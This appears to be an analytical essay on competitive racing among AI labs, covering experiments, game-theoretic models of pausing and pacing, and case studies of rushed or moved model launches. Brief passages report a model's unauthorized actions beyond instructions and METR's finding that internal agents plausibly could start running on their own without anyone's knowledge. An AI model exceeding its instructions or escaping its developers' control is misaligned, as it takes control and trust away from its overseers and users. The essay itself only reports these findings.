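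The clearest pattern was that players responded to an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. The odds of a player choosing unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move, depending on which other factors were included in the analysis. In the type of analysis that was preregistered, the odds were 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

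The evidence that falling behind made players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but only when both players had just chosen safe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice of the game. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

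The rules of the game may also have encouraged players who were behind to be unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study of AI models playing the same game, points out that a setback could happen only to a player who won or tied. Someone who expected to lose could therefore choose unsafe every round and collect the higher payments at no risk, even with no hope of catching up. A real lab in second place can still face lawsuits and lose customers if its model hurts someone.

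Players could also see whether their opponent had chosen the safe or the unsafe option. Rivals can learn from a release how capable a model is, but they learn much less about which tests its developer skipped. If labs behave like these players, a lab's safety effort may depend more on how careless it thinks its rivals are than on how far behind it is.

### Biologists racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides evidence from a real race among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Using these scores, Hill and Stein could measure the care a team took separately from the importance of its protein.

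To find the most contested projects, the researchers used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would get. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-percentile structures over two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

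Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups that map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and they publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other teams. Their quality fell less on important proteins than other teams' quality did, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

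Biologists rushed to publish first even though publishing second was still valuable. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing a race made a team only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention. AI labs might therefore cut corners on safety to be first, even in a market that several of them can share.

This is good evidence that competition lowers quality, but it doesn't show how a team responds when a rival pulls ahead. Structural biologists work largely in secret, so they were reacting to a possible rival whose progress they couldn't see. Later teams also recovered most of the lost quality, though Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A flaw in an AI model, by contrast, could do serious damage before anyone corrected it.

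### How much speed does safety cost?

If safety work didn't slow a lab down, a lab that was behind would gain nothing by skimping on it. The amount it slows a lab down also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the speed a team gives up for safety has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. With full enmity and full information, this would reduce the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent. However, Stafford and colleagues warn that competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks, which could offset some of the gain.

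Safety concerns can delay both a model's launch and its development. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*). Anthropic reportedly put off the main training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

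Cutting safety research may not free up much computing power. In Gan's example, it gets only a tenth as much as capability research. A lab that wants to launch next week can gain much more by cutting a month of testing.

Safety training can also make a model less capable, an effect researchers call a safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The model lost more general ability as it became safer. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss.

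More recent work suggests that developers can reduce the loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that safety must make a model less useful. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the loss to training a model to imitate whole answers it wouldn't have written itself, which disrupts its general reasoning. Training on the model's own answers, and concentrating on the few words that determine whether an answer is safe, gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

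*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificial text to a model's ordinary training data improves its behaviour, with only a marginal effect on its abilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to use safety methods that are easy to add and do little harm to capability. If so, these methods should survive a race better than ones that take more time or money, and a lab that feels behind will be most tempted to drop slow work such as long tests before launch.

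Some safety work makes a product better. Beaumont reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Customers who let an AI agent use their email and bank accounts presumably don't want it to exceed its instructions. OpenAI lost time to the delay, but it may also have avoided angering some customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this argument mathematically. An AI company sells access to businesses, which bear some of the costs when the AI does something unsafe. They will pay more for safer AI, so the company can profit from investing in safety. It generally invests more when those businesses compete with one another. However, the main version of the model has only one AI company. If there were two, a customer might choose a rival's AI that is less safe but much more capable,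 and a lab that had just fallen behind would have good reason to worry about this.

Customers also pay for safety mainly to protect themselves. A business will pay extra for a model that doesn't delete its files, but it gains little if the model also refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Competition for customers should therefore do more to make models reliable than to protect the public from catastrophe. A lab in a hurry could cut its work on preventing weapons misuse or loss of control and lose few sales, at least until something went wrong.

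## When a shared danger gives rivals a reason to slow down

Customers may not pay a lab to prevent a catastrophe, but a large enough catastrophe would end the lab's own profits along with its rivals'. The firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may race anyway, partly because each chooses only once and can't respond to the others. In practice, a lab can slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Whether this benefits the lab depends on how dangerous the technology is and how soon each lab notices its rivals' moves.

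### The point at which two firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. While either is still advancing the frontier, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built.

A firm whose rival has stopped only has to compare two rates. Going a little further raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it may also lose them all. If $\pi$ is its annual profit and $\lambda$ is the hazard rate of disaster, it keeps going as long as

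$$\frac{1}{\pi}\frac{d\pi}{dt} > \lambda.$$

A firm that could raise its profits by 30 percent a year would therefore accept up to a 30 percent annual hazard of disaster. It would do so even if the disaster killed people with no stake in the firm, because it counts only its own profits.

In one example, progress raises each lab's profits by 30 percent a year, and a lab that advances while an equally advanced rival stands still gains a further 50 percent a year by taking the rival's customers. The hazard rate for a disaster starts at 20 percent a year and rises as the technology advances. If the labs split the market evenly whatever they did, both would stop after about a year, when the hazard rate reached 30 percent, and the chance of a disaster by then would be 22 percent. When they compete for customers, they may go on until the hazard rate reaches 80 percent, after about three and a half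 years, and the chance of a disaster by then is 78 percent.

Alder and Birch stop at the three-and-a-half-year point if each can see immediately when the other stops. If Alder stops then, Birch no longer gains enough by continuing alone, so it stops too, and Alder can count on this. If Alder had stopped a year earlier, Birch would have kept going and taken some of its customers. After three and a half years, each lab would rather stop if the other does, so they need to coordinate.

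AI executives have described something similar. Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Executives can say this without committing their labs to anything, so it is weak evidence that either lab would stop.

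The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a hazardous model stays dangerous for as long as people use it, stopping only keeps the hazard from rising. The firm then continues while its proportional profit gain is greater than $\lambda'/(r+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the hazard, $\lambda'$ is how fast it is rising and $r$ is the discount rate. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard is rising by 2 percentage points a year. A firm facing a 10 percent hazard stops when its profit gain falls to 10 percent a year, but a firm facing a 30 percent hazard continues until the gain falls to 5 percent. The second firm has less to lose because a disaster may well end its profits anyway.

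### Late news and distrust

When a lab stops, its rival may learn of it only after a delay. During that delay, the lab that stopped loses customers to the rival, which is still advancing, and both remain in danger. If the delay is long enough, neither lab gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, although stopping remains one.

The delay may have to be very long, though. In another example, a disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. A lab's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If both labs stop now, each expects to earn the equivalent of ten years of its current profit, compared with 1.2 years if they race forever. Stopping is so much better that endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years.

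Labs usually learn of each other's advances within months. They have more trouble confirming that a rival has stopped, because a lab that releases nothing may be training its next model in secret.

Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each lab thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, labs that are willing to stop always race if they see less than a 9 percent chance that their rival is willing too. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop or race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17 percent, endless racing quickly becomes less likely. At 50 percent, two willing labs race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

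These thresholds are low because the danger is so great. If the hazard were 60 percent a year instead of 100, willing labs would race unless they put the chance at 38 percent or more. So labs that agree the technology is dangerous could still race if they think their rivals are reckless.

Faster news can also make things worse. In the original example, with a hazard of 100 percent a year, suppose each lab thinks there is about an 8 percent chance its rival is willing to stop.

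| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What willing labs do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stop immediately or race forever, depending on expectations |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Always race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Sometimes stop, because stopping first can now pay |

If a lab would need years to learn that its rival has stopped, it won't keep racing that long to get proof, so it may stop at an agreed date without it. If the news would arrive somewhat faster, each lab would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If the news would arrive very quickly, a lab can stop first because a willing rival will soon follow. Partial openness between labs could therefore be worse than either secrecy or full openness.

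### Letting safety catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model labs that can advance at any speed, pause, and restart. Safety, meaning safety research and society's preparations, improves steadily but more slowly than a lab can advance at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading lab's capability exceeds what safety can handle. If the leader pauses after passing that point, the danger lasts until safety catches up. "Pacing", a term Amodei used in a September 2026 proposal, means advancing only as fast as safety does.

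Whether labs pace depends on how much profit growth they give up by doing so. Suppose a lab's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$, and the speed of safety is a fraction $g$ of full speed. If both labs pace, each gives up profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. A lab that slows alone gives up more, $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival is still racing and taking its customers.

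Suppose $\alpha$ is 100 percent a year, $\beta$ is 50 percent and $g$ is one half. Each lab then loses 25 percent a year if both pace, and a lab that slows alone loses 50 percent. If the hazard is the same at any distance ahead of safety, there are three regions.

| Hazard when the leader is ahead of safety | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 25 percent a year | Racing only |
| 25 to 50 percent | Either racing or pacing |
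| Above 50 percent | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

Faster safety progress makes restraint cheaper. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 5 and 10 percent.

When one lab is ahead, the follower races and the leader may hold back. Suppose the hazard is 40 percent, the discount rate is 60 percent, and the leader, Alder, is exactly at the level safety can handle. The follower, Birch, needs three months at full speed to reach Alder's present position. If Alder slows to the pace of safety progress, Birch draws level after six months. Compared with racing from the start, Alder expects to earn 27 percent more if both labs then keep to that pace, but 4 percent less if Birch keeps racing and Alder has to join in.

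Birch should race until it draws level in either case. Only the leader's capability causes danger in this model, so Birch's progress raises its own profits without adding to the risk. Catching up quickly also shortens Alder's wait, and Alder would have less reason to hold back if Birch were slower. A follower that hurries while the leader pauses is therefore not necessarily refusing to cooperate, and its behavior after it catches up is better evidence of whether it will.

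But if the leader's capabilities are already far beyond what safety can handle, it races forever, because a pause would leave it in danger for a long time while its rival caught up.

### How hidden progress makes restraint harder

In the model so far, each lab can see how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, during which a new capability earns nothing. A lab that is supposed to be pacing can now race unseen. If pacing means working at half of full speed, racing through a seven-month lag like GPT-4's would give it a lead worth three and a half months of full-speed work. Its rival would start racing as soon as it found out, but could no longer close the gap.

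With the profit and discount rates above, restraint can last only if the lag is no longer than the following.

| Hazard when the leader is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both labs can pace |
|---|---|
| Below 25 percent a year | None |
| 28 percent | 4 months |
| 30 percent | 7 months |
| 35 percent | 16 months |
| 40 percent | 27 months |
| 50 percent or more | Any lag |

A release can therefore start a race between labs that had been holding back, because it may show them that one lab has stopped doing so. But keeping the model secret only delays their response and gives that lab a larger lead when they find out. If labs expect each other to advance in secret, they have little reason to hold back. Withholding a model from the public helps only if the lab also slows its internal work, or at least shows rivals how far it has got, as Anthropic did when it published scores for Mythos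 Preview.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, seeing a rival's capability often made a close race more dangerous. Teams in that model chose their safety levels only once, so they couldn't use the information to reward restraint or punish rivals who showed none.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside labs to make hidden progress visible. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried something close to this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the month ending on 16 March and came out on 19 May. Rivals who relied on a report like this would learn of hidden progress about two months late, still much sooner than they learned of GPT-4. But METR was studying whether AI agents might escape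 their developers' control, not whether any lab was keeping to an agreed pace.

METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. The model with a lag assumes that a capability becomes dangerous only once a lab deploys it. If AI systems used only inside a lab are dangerous too, a lab that keeps its progress secret exposes everyone to a risk that its rivals can't see.

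### Three labs in an illustrative scenario

Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds labs up when a disaster would ruin all of them. The scenario starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Slower development gives safety research more time, which makes every later model less dangerous.

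| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to the end of the scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs, with no reward for finishing early relative to rivals | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

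The common rule sets the same research share for every lab and maximizes their combined expected profit. It delays development until another month would reduce the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate, $r$. A racing lab demands a much larger reduction before it will accept another month:

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi_p = 3 \times 0.25\% + 7.5\% \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 8.3\%.$$

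Here $N$ is the number of labs, $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and $\pi_p$ is the share of the labs' total expected value that goes to the winner. The discount rate is multiplied by three because a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together. Most of the 8.3 percent, however, comes from competition for the prize. Arriving a year before a rival makes a lab's odds of beating that rival 2.5 times as high.

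Restraint by a single lab lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is only 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. The rivals slow down because each is more likely to win, so it has less to gain from speed and more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up instead.

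More safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race either. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise their research share to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, won't slow the race.

If labs immediately shared every capability finding, none could get ahead, so each would have the same reason to slow down as under the common rule. An ordinary release falls far short of this because it comes after a delay and reveals few of the lab's methods. Even a lab that releases a model's weights has a head start while it keeps its next project private. Foreign rivals could also use the shared findings, a possibility the model omits.

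The 18 months is an assumption, not a forecast of what competition would produce. Like the 75 percent risk and the three labs, it comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The project described itself as "highly uncertain" and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The model produced the 69 months, but that figure depends on how much safety research helps. Gan chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. If safety research didn't help at all, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would favour speed.

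The conclusion that the contest causes most of the racing is also less certain than the table suggests. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the danger it causes closes only 39 percent. These figures fall to 69 and 20 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent.

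In Gan's calculation, no contest strength makes labs settle on a 50 percent research share if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12 percent. At a low enough risk, labs would go past 50 percent even without a contest, because they are impatient and don't count the danger to others. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates weren't specifically about full-speed development, which is presumably riskier, but many experts might still put its risk below the roughly 12 percent that the calculation requires.

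Restraint may also become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the scenario to two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader pauses alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If both pause but keep adding computing power, either could later break the agreement and advance faster than before. After two years, the follower could catch up in under six months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. At the assumed monitoring costs, the agreement lasts 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if those costs are halved. Labs that paused but kept buying chips would have the same problem.

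### How this differs from a patent race

A shared danger can reverse the main predictions of an ordinary patent race.

| What happens | Ordinary patent race | Race with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pulls ahead | Leader speeds up, follower slows down or quits | Leader may pause, follower keeps racing |
| Follower draws level | Both speed up | Both may slow to safety's pace |
| Labs see each other's progress sooner | Follower quits at a smaller lead | Restraint usually becomes easier |

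Secrecy can prolong a patent race by giving the follower a chance to overtake the leader, and it can prolong a race that involves a shared danger by undermining restraint.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps racing partly because development costs nothing. A real follower has to pay for chips and staff, so a clear lead could still discourage it even if everyone feared a disaster. Both firms in the model also know exactly how large the hazard is. Real labs may disagree, and a lab that thinks the risk is 5 percent will keep racing when a lab that thinks it is 40 percent wants to pause. The second lab might then reasonably treat the first as if it will never stop.

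Altman's promise to bring releases forward after DeepSeek's model is consistent with a patent race, but also with a race that carries a shared danger, if OpenAI thought the danger was low or didn't expect rivals to hold back. A better test would be how followers respond when a leader visibly slows its development. We would expect them to hurry to catch up in either kind of race, but only a shared danger would give them a reason to slow down once they were level with the leader.

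## Launches brought forward after a rival's release

Launch dates are easier to check than development pace or safety effort, because launches are public and labs sometimes tell people in advance when to expect one, while research effort is mostly hidden. But showing that a lab brought a launch forward requires knowing when it originally planned to launch, and the best-known stories of labs rushing to answer a rival are often vague about this.

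### ChatGPT and Google's Bard

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had spent years developing chatbots, including LaMDA, but had kept them from most of the public. According to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, Google worried that its prototypes might harm users or society, and one executive warned that AI could make things up and use toxic language.

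Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google was in a "code red", based on internal memos and a recording of a meeting. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had redirected several groups to respond to ChatGPT. Employees in research, trust and safety, and other departments were to develop and release new AI products until a conference in May. The plans in the recording were fairly cautious. Google intended to offer LaMDA to other companies through its cloud business, and might limit prototypes to 500,000 users. Li noted in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* that it wasn't clear whether Google meant to announce products by the May conference.

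Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It began admitting users on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release and about seven weeks before the conference. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, a model Google already had.

It is harder to say how much earlier Bard came out because of ChatGPT. The closest thing to evidence of Google's original schedule is a remark Pichai made in 2025. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because the product still had a lot of issues. He could mean a few months after Bard's actual release. But he was describing Google's position when ChatGPT appeared, so he could also mean a few months after that, which is when Bard did come out. In that case, ChatGPT may have changed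 the date very little. The first reading seems more likely, since Google is unlikely to have disrupted so many teams just to keep to its schedule.

Google, which already knew how to make a chatbot, was responding to ChatGPT's popularity more than to its technology. OpenAI had put ChatGPT together in 13 days, fearing that rivals would release chatbots first, and had used an updated version of a model from 2020. Rivals complained that the technology wasn't all that new, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Meta had released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, months earlier, and it had flopped. But ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within two months, which showed Google how many people wanted a chatbot. Google also learned how much it could lose by waiting, because Microsoft planned to build OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, which threatened Google's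 main business.

The leaked memos and recording are good evidence that Google moved staff. They are weaker evidence about Bard's launch date, because they don't include a previously planned date for a public chatbot. Evidence about other companies' responses to ChatGPT has the same problem. For example, the Times article relayed a report that the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a similar chatbot for March 2023, but not whether Baidu had originally planned a later launch.

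### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's promise

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight days later, Altman posted that it was an impressive model for its price and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", without saying which ones. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes the post. OpenAI launched two notable products within the next week, but it had already announced a date for one of them.

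That product was o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI said in December 2024 that it could be out by the end of January, after outside researchers had tested it, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman thanked the outside safety testers in a post, said that OpenAI had finalized a version, and promised to release it in about two weeks. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, two weeks after that post.

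*Reasoning in High Gear*, a newsletter article about o3-mini, notes that the model came out soon after R1. The launch came 11 days after R1 and three days after Altman's promise, but OpenAI seems to have been keeping to the schedule it announced in December. R1 can't have shortened the outside testing either, since OpenAI had a finished version before R1 appeared. R1 may still have made OpenAI more determined to meet its deadline, and without it o3-mini might have slipped by a few days, as software often does.

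The other product was deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives its release date as 2 February, 13 days after R1. OpenAI had not announced a date in advance, so this could be one of the releases Altman meant. But deep research used o3, the larger model in the same family, which OpenAI had already unveiled in December. If R1 did bring deep research forward, it sped up the product's release but not the development of the underlying model.

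In December 2025 Altman said that there had been a code red over DeepSeek too, according to *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025). Windows Central quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's product strategy. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that he did not consider DeepSeek's model a big research update inside OpenAI, though he credited its makers with some smart product choices. These statements are consistent if OpenAI learned from R1 that it was packaging and pricing its models badly, but learned little that was useful for research. It would then have had good reason to change its launches and much less reason to change its research.

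R1 may have changed what OpenAI released as well as when. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported on 1 February that Altman thought the company needed a new approach to open models. That August, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss. If that was a response to R1, it took over six months, so looking only at launches in the weeks after a release would miss it.

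Other American labs also released models that winter. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, came out 35 days after R1, but it's impossible to tell whether Anthropic hurried without an earlier planned date for comparison. Altman's promise is unusual because he publicly announced a response to a named rival, but the only launch that can be checked against an earlier schedule kept its original date.

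### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Google released Gemini 3. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5 came out on 7 August and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, a gap of 97 days. The gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was only 29 days. OpenAI executives said the company develops several models at once, so the shorter gap doesn't mean it built GPT-5.2 in 29 days, though the timing looks hurried.

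The Verge reported that OpenAI moved the GPT-5.2 launch up from later in December, which is more specific evidence than the timing alone. Its anonymous sources also said that the model was "ready to be released" and that OpenAI was now aiming for 9 December, according to the text reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2025). OpenAI didn't reply to The Verge before publication. The Independent put the original date in late December.

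At the launch, OpenAI denied that it had moved the date. Simo had already said that the code red wasn't the reason the model came out that week. Max Schwarzer, who led the team for the later stages of training, told reporters that the company had talked about that specific week "many months ago", according to VentureBeat.

A third version appears in *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model* (Curry, 2025), which relayed reports in early December that a model code-named Garlic could debut "earlier than planned in the new year". The phrase could mean that OpenAI had planned to launch it in 2026. Accounts differ on which model Garlic was. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) identifies it as GPT-5.2, while VentureBeat, on the day GPT-5.2 launched, described it as a later project with a different design.

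| Source | Original launch date | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarzer, for OpenAI | The week of 8 December | None |
| The Verge's sources | Later in December | At most 20 days |
| Reports about Garlic, if it was GPT-5.2 | Early 2026 | At least 3 weeks |

The first two versions could both be true. Companies often set a launch date months ahead, let it slip as problems appear, and then decide that they can't accept the delay. OpenAI may have planned to launch in the second week of December, let the date slip towards the end of the month, and then returned to the original week after Gemini 3's release. This is only a guess, but it would mean that Schwarzer and The Verge's sources are both right, and that Gemini 3 still brought the launch forward.

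*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report that some OpenAI employees asked the company to delay the launch so that they could improve the model, and that executives overruled them. This is separate evidence of haste, but the Journal doesn't say that OpenAI had moved the date, which might have been set months earlier. It also doesn't say whether the employees were worried about safety or only about quality.

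OpenAI had reasons to deny that it was rushing. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), the company was facing several lawsuits and a lot of criticism for hurrying models to market despite safety risks. Simo told reporters that OpenAI hadn't rushed GPT-5.2 and that the model was safer than its predecessors. The anonymous sources may also have had motives, which readers can't judge. The Verge's account still seems somewhat more likely than the denial, but a dated schedule could overturn it.

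Simo did say that the code red had helped with the release. In Rogelberg's account, the extra resources helped "expedite" it, which is a stronger claim than the words Kahn quotes from the same briefing. The launch came only ten days after Altman's memo, so the extra staff could have helped finish the product or prepare enough computing power for it, but they could hardly have changed the model much.

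Outside customers were already testing GPT-5.2 before the code red. In his 1 December memo, Altman promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, according to Goldman. VentureBeat reports that the model's training data ended on 31 August, 11 weeks before Gemini 3 came out. If Gemini 3 affected GPT-5.2, it changed only the release date, because OpenAI had already built the model.

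OpenAI had also felt pressure before Gemini 3. In August 2025, Google released an image generator, Nano Banana, which was so popular that the Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. The Journal reports that OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange" in October and told staff to focus on making ChatGPT grow faster. Some of the hurry that people attributed to Gemini 3 may therefore have begun a month before its release.

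### What a code red delays

There is much better evidence that Gemini 3 delayed some of OpenAI's launches than that it brought GPT-5.2 forward. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed through its own sources that Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work. The delays affected advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, according to Kahn and colleagues. Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

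Other delays that month had different causes. OpenAI had promised to let ChatGPT produce adult content starting in December, but postponed this to the first quarter of 2026. Simo said the company still needed to get better at telling teenagers from adults. Attributing everything OpenAI postponed or released in December to Gemini 3 would exaggerate that model's influence.

The text that Low reprints names Sora as an example of the side projects and says only that OpenAI "may have to" pause its pursuit of artificial general intelligence to give customers what they want. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* gives a more definite summary of the Journal's article, in which Altman had told teams to pause that work. If that is right, Google's release would have slowed OpenAI's research. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the code red applied to ChatGPT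 as a product and not solely to model development.

OpenAI launched a new image generator on 16 December, which Kahn and colleagues describe as an answer to Nano Banana. A week earlier, the Journal had reported that OpenAI planned to release a faster model in January, with better images and a better personality, and that Altman would then end the code red. The image generator was probably separate from that release, because Kahn and colleagues, writing the day after it came out, still expected a second big product update in late January. But it could have been part of the January release, moved up by a few weeks.

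Code reds are also less exceptional than they sound. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declares one when it wants everyone to focus on a single goal. Kahn and colleagues mention an earlier one prompted by Anthropic's Claude. Altman compares a new competitor to a pandemic, in which acting early matters most, and expects to declare one or two code reds a year for a long time.

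A product that OpenAI releases during a code red may have been due then anyway. If the company did declare two eight-week code reds a year, they would cover 16 of 52 weeks, so about three in ten of its launches would fall during one even if code reds had no effect on launch dates.

Altman also acted before he knew how much Gemini 3 would hurt OpenAI. By the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, he was saying that Gemini 3 had affected the company's figures less than it had feared, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. When a lab responds this quickly, its plans depend on its executives' fears about a rival's release, so they could change even if the release does not hurt its business.

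### Moved dates in 2026

The clearest change to a launch date in 2026 came from the American government. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 more widely in June, but Altman told staff that it would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to The Information, officials were approving access "customer by customer". Altman thought cooperating was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release on 9 July.

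OpenAI released GPT-5.6 exactly 30 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. This interval shows little about how OpenAI responded to its rival, because the GPT-5.6 launch was delayed and the government intervened in both releases. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its more restricted version, Mythos 5, for all users after an export control order on 12 June.

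Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became available on the same day, so neither company could have been reacting to the other's release, though either might have heard rumours beforehand. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

Also on 9 July, a report circulated that OpenAI was rushing GPT-6 to counter Anthropic's Fable 5.1. AInauten's *OpenAI Reportedly Rushes ChatGPT 6 Release to Counter Fable 5.1* traces the report to the website Geeky Gadgets, which relied on another outlet, Universe of AI, and notes that the main claims were unconfirmed. The report predicted a launch within a month. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight weeks later. Because the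 report was wrong about the date, it is poor evidence that OpenAI brought the launch forward, though the company may have hurried and still taken that long.

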